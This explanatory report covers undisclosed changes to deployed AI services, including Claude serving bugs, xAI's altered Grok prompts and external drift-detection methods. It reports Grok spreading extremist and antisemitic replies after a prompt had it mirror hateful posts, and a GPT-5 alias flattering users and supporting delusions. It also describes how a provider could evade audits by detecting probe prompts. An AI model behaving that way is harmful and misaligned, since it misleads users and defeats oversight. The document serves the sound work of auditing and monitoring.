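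The three faults also made one another harder to diagnose. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equal quality on all of them. In the last days of August, one customer might see Thai characters from Opus 4.1, another might get consistently weak answers from Sonnet 4, and a third, using Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud, might see nothing wrong, so no single cause explained what all three saw. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked like ordinary maintenance.

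Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search still further. They limit how and when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the failing examples they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating the problems users report, but didn't propose relaxing the rules. It also asked users to send more reports through the thumbs-down button and a command in Claude Code, and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

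### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Half a year later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), dated 23 April, traced another run of complaints to three changes across Claude Code and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) stresses that neither the model weights nor the API had changed.

One of the changes was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes worked so long that the screen seemed frozen. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the effort level controls how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before returning to the user. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and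 much faster on most tasks, but users found it noticeably less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog inside the product, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, rejected complaints about a lack of transparency, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also denied that a shortage of computing power caused the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). However, the notice helped only people who could change the default, and Fortune noted that Pro subscribers couldn't do so in Cowork, a related product, or in the desktop version of Claude.

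The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped an update to Claude Code that was meant to make resuming a session cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, after the user returned, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model still had a record of what it had done but gradually lost the record of why.

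Users said Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits early. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff had all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

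The remaining change was a two-sentence edit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with instructions to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't say how many other evaluations showed no drop, so the 3% may be the worst result of many.

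Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that could make the model less intelligent. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. Many had been using a version for testing new features, so some of their experience came from a different deployed system.

### Grok's altered instructions

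Grok answers people in its own app and, as @grok, in public replies on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users on X. xAI blamed employees for two and a faulty update for the third.

In February, users who inspected Grok's system prompt found a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed it to an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that Musk had not been involved. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and that Babuschkin saw this as evidence that the system was working. Making the prompt visible did help users find the line, but Babuschkin also wrote that the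 employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, which means xAI's internal controls had already failed.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, somebody changed Grok's system prompt again. Grok then made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users had asked, for example, how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned and what happened in a wrestling match. CNBC got the same behaviour when it tested Grok.

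xAI's explanation was that an unauthorised modification had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of company policy, and that whoever made it had got round the review process. xAI published neither the person's name nor the text of the edit. It promised to put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also announced extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

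The July incident had a different cause, an update that xAI made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July to code that supplies instructions to @grok. The update restored old instructions that the company had meant to retire. By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it also accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods and tagged an X account that appeared unrelated to her. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

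xAI apologised and, like Anthropic the following year, used ablations to find the lines responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces them. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. The thread is part of the model's input, so under a post about cooking the instruction produces a friendly reply, and under a hateful post it produces more hate. A tester who tried the same lines only on ordinary posts could have found them harmless.

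xAI removed the old code and restructured the system around it. But its explanation covers only half of what happened. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, considered it credulous to blame a prompt update, because other companies' models don't turn to Nazism after a small change to their instructions. Willison adds that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, xAI must have been laxer about safety than its competitors. The returning instructions can explain why Grok changed that night. They can't explain why a few sentences were enough to override whatever safety training it had had.

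The incident also affected Grok's next model, Grok 4. Within days of its release, xAI noticed that when asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found the viral story and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity. The answer had depended only on what other people had recently written online, not on an edit to the prompt or a change to the weights.

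### Whether the published prompts are the ones in use

The July incident was an early test of the promise xAI had made in May, and it went badly because an incomplete public record led Willison to the wrong explanation. When Grok's behaviour changed, he checked the published prompt and suspected a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, xAI blamed different lines, including a sentence about offending people. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this sentence had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the GitHub collection by hand, and Willison urged it to publish new prompts automatically whenever they went live.

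xAI did publish its prompt fixes for Grok 4 later that month. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed five sets of published prompts, among them those for Grok 4 and for the bot on X, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

Publication then seems to have stopped. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt collection as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects there that same month. It would be surprising if xAI had left its prompts unchanged for those ten months, since it had changed them several times in the summer of 2025. In July 2026, it released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the system prompt, but as a single upload with no earlier versions, so the release doesn't show what had changed over time.

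In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Anthropic has published them since August 2024, but only for Claude's website and mobile apps, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The published prompts also leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. The word limits that harmed coding in April 2026 were in the prompt of a different product, Claude Code.

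### What a test of the weights would have missed

An auditor with a copy of Sonnet 4's weights in August 2025 could have confirmed that the file was identical to the one evaluated before release, run it on properly configured servers and got the same good scores. The auditor would have missed the routing error, the misconfigured TPUs and the compiler bug, because none of them was in the file. In spring 2026, the same auditor could have run Opus 4.6 at high effort, with its full reasoning history and no word limits, and again found nothing wrong.

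An auditor with Grok's weights and a neutral prompt would likewise have missed all three altered prompts. But by running the model with a range of bad instructions, including one to match the tone of hateful posts, the auditor could still have learned how easily a prompt could push it into extremism. No such test of Claude's weights could have predicted that a router would send requests to the wrong servers.

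Tests of the live service would have found xAI's prompt change much sooner than Anthropic's routing fault. If an altered prompt shows up in half of all answers, ten unrelated questions will reveal it 99.9% of the time. If a routing fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is a 92% chance that all ten questions reach the right servers, and a misrouted answer may look normal anyway. This helps explain why xAI's July fault lasted 16 hours, while Anthropic took 30 days from the start of its routing fault to begin deploying a fix.

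The effects of a prompt edit aren't always so conspicuous. Anthropic's word limits were about as short as the lines that xAI blamed in July, but their effect showed up only in a wider set of evaluations. Because prompt edits are text, though, anyone who can read the live prompt can compare it with the approved one and find a new line before measuring any effect on the answers, as Grok's users did in February 2025. This check would not have found the compiler bug, which left no trace in Claude's instructions.

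## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Most customers can't read a live prompt or inspect a server, but they can send the same requests on two dates and compare the responses. Since 2023, researchers have found much cheaper ways to do this. Early studies graded the answers and compared the scores. Later methods test only whether both sets of answers could have come from the same system, regardless of their quality.

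### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 had to decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and it was right 97.6% of the time in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

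Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version also called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed. They also objected that the coding test failed any answer containing more than bare code. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, so even correct ones failed.

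Chen and colleagues revised the paper in response. They doubled the number of tasks, mixed 500 composites in with the primes, and tested the programs again after removing the surrounding text. These are some of the revised results for GPT-4:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed without the extra text | 52% | 70% |
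| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The coding result reversed. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems and worse at obeying the instruction to return only code.

The choice of composites probably explains most of the 84% for prime numbers, which seems to contradict the claim that the March version was guessing. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with such a small factor. A model that detects small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would be right almost every time on Chen and colleagues' mixture, but only half the time with Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

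The two teams still disagree about what the March version was doing. In its written working on whether 19,997 is prime, it listed the primes it needed to check, then stated that none of them divided the number, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues considered such working mostly sound, with some arithmetic slips, while Narayanan and Kapoor considered it an imitation of a calculation.

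Both teams accept that GPT-4's behaviour changed. The average length of its answers about primes fell from 638 characters to about four, even though the prompt asked it to work step by step, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this drop. They also agree that such a change can break a product. For example, a company that feeds GPT-4's code straight into another program has a problem if the code arrives with extra marks around it, even if the code itself is good.

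A control gives the best evidence that the changes were more than chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends this kind of check, called a null test, for every study of drift. Without one, nobody can tell whether a rise in bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is real.

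Scores can also hide changes. On the medical exam, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers were different in June, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points because corrected answers nearly offset new mistakes.

However, Chen and colleagues didn't detect an unannounced change. OpenAI offered the two snapshots at the same time under different names, so the comparison could show how much an update changed the model's behaviour, but not whether a provider had swapped the model behind a fixed name.

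### From marking answers to comparing distributions

Detecting a model swap behind an unchanged name requires repeated testing, which is expensive with benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks also need questions with answers that a program can mark, but many customers use models for summaries or conversation, which have no single right answer.

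Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid marking altogether. The customer collects one sample of answers from a trusted source, the reference, and another from the API, with the same prompts and settings. The test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the share of positions at which both have the same token or character. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average agreement between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average between two API answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one of each, the distance between the two systems is

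$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose two reference answers agree at 40% of positions, as do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 28%. Then $D = 0.40 + 0.40 - 0.56 = 0.24$. If both samples came from the same system, a reference answer and an API answer would also agree at about 40% of positions, and $D$ would be close to zero. Counting identical answers wouldn't work, because two long answers are almost never identical even when nothing has changed.

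In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median detection rate across several kinds of change was 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text so that software can recognise it as machine-written. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code when the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

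Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies were serving four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, so the researchers could run the originals as a reference. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the originals at both common levels of precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks and Together, disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. Together's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that Together didn't learn of the work before publication.

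An outsider can't run the original of a closed model such as GPT-4o or Claude. The only reference is a sample collected earlier from the same API, so the insurer could use the answers it archived in March. The test would then show whether the system had changed since March, but not whether the March system was the one the provider had evaluated.

Other researchers apply the same idea to different features of the output. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each available tool. For a customer whose assistant sends emails, this matters more than the wording of its answers.

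### A one-letter prompt

The text of an answer shows only which tokens the software drew. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest token probabilities, called log probabilities. For example, a log probability of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, return between 5 and 20 log probabilities on request.

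Chauvin and colleagues' method, log probability tracking, sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and reads the log probabilities listed with it. Like the answers, these log probabilities vary slightly between requests, so comparing two replies directly would raise constant false alarms. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

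Here is an invented example. The insurer sends "x" four times in March and four times in April, and only the tokens "I" and "Hello" appear in the replies:

| Request | "I", March | "Hello", March | "I", April | "Hello", April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.17 | −0.58 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.23 | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
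| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The statistic $S$ is the average gap between the two months' averages. With $n$ tokens, and with $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ as the March and April averages for token $i$,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right| = \frac{0.10 + 0.20}{2} = 0.15$$

A permutation test checks whether 0.15 is more than chance would produce. If nothing changed between March and April, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight requests into two groups of four should give a similar $S$. There are 70 such divisions. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give a value as high as 0.15. The p-value, the chance of a gap this large if nothing changed, is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%, below the usual 5% threshold. With three requests a month, the p-value could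 not fall below 10%, because there would be only 20 divisions. Chauvin and colleagues use ten requests on each side in their experiments and try a random selection of the 184,756 possible divisions.

Eight requests are enough in this example because each one returns precise probabilities. The probability of "Hello" rises from about 30% to 37%. Someone who could only count how often the reply began with "Hello" would need about 800 replies from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

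To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes a model and produces 58 altered versions by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest change is a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. They applied it to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared three methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for the original. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The costs are for hourly monitoring at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

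| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944) overlap, but their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The low score of Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict its earlier results, because many TinyChange alterations are far subtler than quantization. Log probability tracking is poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning that moves the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

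### Thirty-seven alarms, none at OpenAI

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They couldn't use the permutation test's usual threshold because a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms over the endpoints' combined 42.8 years (about 375,000 hours) of monitoring. Instead, they compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

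Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and check. The company that hosts such a model can still quantize it, change the serving software or alter the template around the prompt. Most of the monitored endpoints also served open-weight models, so these models would have accounted for most of the suspected changes anyway. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

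None of the alarms came from OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which were monitored for a combined 6.9 years. At the study's average rate, they would have produced about six. If changes occur independently, the chance of seeing none at that rate is below 1%, so these endpoints were very probably more stable than the study's average. At least one, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, was a dated snapshot, and OpenAI seems to have kept its promise not to change it in any large way.

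The result doesn't rule out a change by OpenAI, because the alarm rule ignores small shifts. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The insurer's 0.15 would have been far too small to trigger the alarm. The result also doesn't cover ChatGPT, which is a different deployed system.

It also reveals little about OpenAI's newer models. A developer reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the API rejects requests for log probabilities from several GPT-5 models and from `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, although some requests to GPT-5.1 still return them.

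Another study found that the model behind one of OpenAI's aliases changed greatly in the same year. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a simulated user who shows signs of delusion or believes in conspiracies. They took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, let each conversation run for 20 turns, and had GPT-5 grade every reply. In August 2025, the model behind `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery or support for a delusion, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October, the ratio was about one to ten.

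Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results with data the benchmark's creator collected in August. But they also repeated the test on `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which behaved about the same in both months. If a difference in set-up or grading had caused the reversal, it should have affected that model too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model behind the newer alias. An alias permits this, but anyone who relied on the August result in October would have been badly misinformed.

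Among the other closed providers, the field study raised one alarm for xAI's Grok 4 and one for GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Azure uses its own filters and servers, so the second alarm doesn't show that OpenAI changed the model. Anthropic and Google weren't among the ten providers.

Even if the monitoring had included Anthropic, it would almost certainly have missed the company's routing fault in August 2025. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, so there was only about an 18% chance that any of a day's 24 requests would reach the wrong server, and one odd reply among 24 barely changes the average. The method works best for changes that affect every request.

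### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most endpoints on OpenRouter don't return log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses only the text of the reply. It chooses prompts so that even a tiny change in the model is likely to change that text.

It relies on the effect of temperature. When two tokens are well ahead of all others and their scores differ by $\delta$, the probability that the software picks the one with the higher score is

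$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens' scores are tied, so that each has a 50% chance, and then an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to only 51.2%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, so a prompt that used to produce two different replies now almost always produces the same one. If one token had been ahead by a full point before the update, it would have been chosen almost every time both before and after, and the test would have missed the update. A low temperature therefore makes the test extremely sensitive, but only for tied prompts.

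Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between runs make them common in practice. To find them, B3IT sends many single-token prompts, each three times, at the lowest temperature the API allows. It keeps the prompts that get more than one answer as border inputs, then samples each 50 times as a reference.

After that, each check takes only three replies to each of five border inputs. Using several inputs protects against false alarms. If two tokens are still equally likely, all three replies to one input will match a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five inputs at once only about once in a thousand checks.

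On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also required only text, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT performed nearly as well as log probability tracking.

Border inputs were also fairly easy to find on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78% of them, in some cases only by paying for extra reasoning tokens. A customer has to repeat the search for every model, because a border input for one model is no more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

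The researchers monitored 53 endpoints from a separate, earlier selection daily for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting only those in which the new pattern lasted at least four days. Checking these endpoints every hour would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

One of the eight alarms matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, Together began redirecting requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and came shortly after Together had redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1. Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made the same swap, but Chauvin and colleagues have no confirmation of this.

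B3IT can't monitor every model. It requires access to the first token the model produces, which for a reasoning model is part of its reasoning. When Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of two of OpenAI's open-weight models, the method failed. It also requires a low temperature, and GPT-5 accepts only the default of 1, according to an error message a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Neither of the two cheapest methods therefore works on some of OpenAI's recent closed models. A customer can still compare the full text of many answers, but this costs much more.

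### Detection and attribution

In the Together case, a public record explained the alarm. Most alarms have no such explanation, and none of these tests can identify the cause, because new weights, a reworded system prompt, different rounding on new chips and a misconfigured server can all shift the same probabilities. Without a record of when providers made changes, researchers can't calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the tests missed.

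Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, try to identify the model behind an endpoint. They study relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. Their test asks a model to pick from a short list of, for example, numbers, letters or colours. Models have strong and differing preferences, so 50 answers to each of five questions make a usable fingerprint. The test compares the relay's fingerprint with one from the official API of the model it claims to serve. Each check costs between $0.003 and $0.048. In experiments with 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test detected most of the 240 possible substitutions of one model for another.

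To identify the substitute, the auditor also needs fingerprints of the models the relay might be using. Suppose the official model picks blue 70% of the time, green 20% and red 10%, while a cheaper model picks blue 30%, green 40% and red 30%. If the relay's answers are 50% blue, 30% green and 20% red, they are consistent with the relay sending half its requests to the cheaper model.

However, a reworded system prompt on the genuine model could produce the same percentages. Miao and colleagues found that configuration changes can trigger the test even when the model is genuine, and acknowledge that the comparison alone can't distinguish a substitution from added tools or another change in the serving software. The procedure also always picks a best match from the candidates, so if the true substitute isn't on the list, the auditor may accuse the relay of using a model it didn't use. An accusation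 of fraud needs more evidence, such as billing records or an admission.

An alarm also doesn't measure how much harm a change does. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance $D$ and the difference in accuracy on a coding test, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some of the largest distances were between two endpoints that both failed nearly every problem, but in different ways. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which few users would notice. A customer who gets an alarm still has to test whether the change matters for its own use.

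Tests that score behaviour can also miss a change in a model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share of advice that was subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to questions about its own interests, human oversight and harmful requests looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A customer who tested such a model with reasoning on, and later turned it off to save money, would have had no warning that the answers would get worse. Kaplan therefore argues that a report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed.

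Providers can make detection harder, whether they mean to or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. For log probability tracking, that would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still very cheap. Contract terms that restrict benchmarking may be a bigger obstacle for a company that wants to publish its results.

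A dishonest provider could also recognise the test, because few real customers send the single letter "x" every hour. A relay could then pass such requests to the genuine model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues expect that this evasion would create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. An auditor can make the test harder to recognise by varying the prompts and hiding them among ordinary requests, but this increases the cost of the audit.

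## Claude's Microsoft 365 connector: from read-only to write access

Outsiders often have to infer changes to a model from its answers, but Anthropic has documented most changes to Claude's connector for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email, calendar, file and chat services. When Anthropic launched the connector in October 2025, Claude could only use it to search and read. A year later, under the same name, the connector also let Claude send email, delete files and post messages to colleagues. Anthropic left some of these tools off by default for existing customers, but it plans to end that default on or after 9 December 2026.

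### From searching to sending

At first, the connector was available only on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, and an administrator had to enable it. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude and your productivity platforms*, presented it as a way to search files in SharePoint and OneDrive, email in Outlook and conversations in Teams. According to Windows Central's *How Anthropic's Claude AI now enhances Outlook, Teams, and OneDrive*, Claude couldn't use it to create, delete or modify anything.

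In April 2026, Anthropic opened the connector to every plan, including the free one (McCann, *Anthropic Expands Claude Microsoft 365 Integration for All User Plans*, 2026). *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude*, a review published that month by Office 365 for IT Pros, warned that the long list of permissions might alarm security teams. It added that the risk was limited because Claude could reach only what the signed-in user could reach and the permissions were read-only.

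The connector stopped being read-only on 7 July 2026. That day's entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced write tools for drafting, sending and organising email, managing calendar events, changing mailbox settings, and creating and updating files. Access to Teams stayed read-only, and Anthropic's product documentation from that month, *Microsoft 365 connector*, states that Claude "cannot send Teams messages". In September, Anthropic launched write tools for Teams that let Claude send messages, according to Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*.

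Existing customers didn't get all of these tools automatically. As late as 29 October, Anthropic promised in its security guide that the write tools would be blocked for organisations that had used the connector before those tools launched, "until an admin enables them". It also blocked the Teams tools for every organisation until an administrator enabled each one. In November, Anthropic set an end date for the block and loosened the rules on user approval. Around the same time, it began accepting personal Microsoft accounts, which have the write tools on from the start.

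### What the new scopes permit

Claude reaches Microsoft 365 through Microsoft Graph, an interface that checks each request against the scopes an organisation has granted. This table compares the scopes for reading with those that Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* lists for writing. The last column gives the number of tools that need each writing scope, according to Anthropic's security guide.

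| Area | Scopes for reading | Added for writing | What the added scope permits | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadBasic`, `Mail.Read.Shared`, `MailboxFolder.Read`, `MailboxItem.Read` | `Mail.Send` | Sending and forwarding email | 3 |
| Email | As above | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Creating, changing and deleting drafts; moving and labelling messages | 11 |
| Mailbox settings | `MailboxSettings.Read` | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Managing categories, inbox rules and automatic replies | 6 |
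| Calendar | `Calendars.Read`, `Calendars.Read.Shared` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Creating, changing, deleting and answering events | 4 |
| Files | `Files.Read`, `Files.Read.All`, `Sites.Read.All` | `Files.ReadWrite.All` | Creating, changing and deleting files and folders | 7 |
| Teams chats | `Chat.Read`, `Chat.ReadBasic`, `ChatMember.Read`, `ChatMessage.Read` | `ChatMessage.Send` | Sending a message in an existing chat | 1 |
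| Teams chats | As above | `Chat.Create` | Starting a new chat | 1 |
| Teams channels | `Team.ReadBasic.All`, `Channel.ReadBasic.All`, `ChannelMessage.Read.All` | `ChannelMessage.Send` | Posting and replying in a channel | 2 |
| Finding people | `User.ReadBasic.All` | `People.Read` | Looking up colleagues to start a chat with | – |

The connector also has five scopes for reading meeting records and five for sign-in and basic profile data, none of which has a writing counterpart. In total, Claude has 7 tools for reading and searching and 35 for writing.

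Because a scope can cover several tools, an organisation can't always allow a harmless tool and block a risky one at Microsoft's end. For example, `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` lets Claude set an out-of-office reply, but also create inbox rules, which process incoming mail automatically. Microsoft offers no narrower scope for creating such rules. An organisation that wants the replies but not the rules has to grant the scope and block the rule tool in Claude's settings.

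All of these permissions are delegated, so Claude acts as the signed-in user and can't do anything that person can't. Shared mailboxes stay read-only. Delegated access still covers a lot for most employees. For example, someone with permission to delete a department's shared folder can now have Claude delete it, deliberately or by mistake.

### Three gates for every write

The first section described four gates between a model and an outside service. One of them, the server's list of tools, has been open since Anthropic added the write tools. An administrator of the organisation's Microsoft accounts, an owner of its Claude account, and the employee each control one of the other three.

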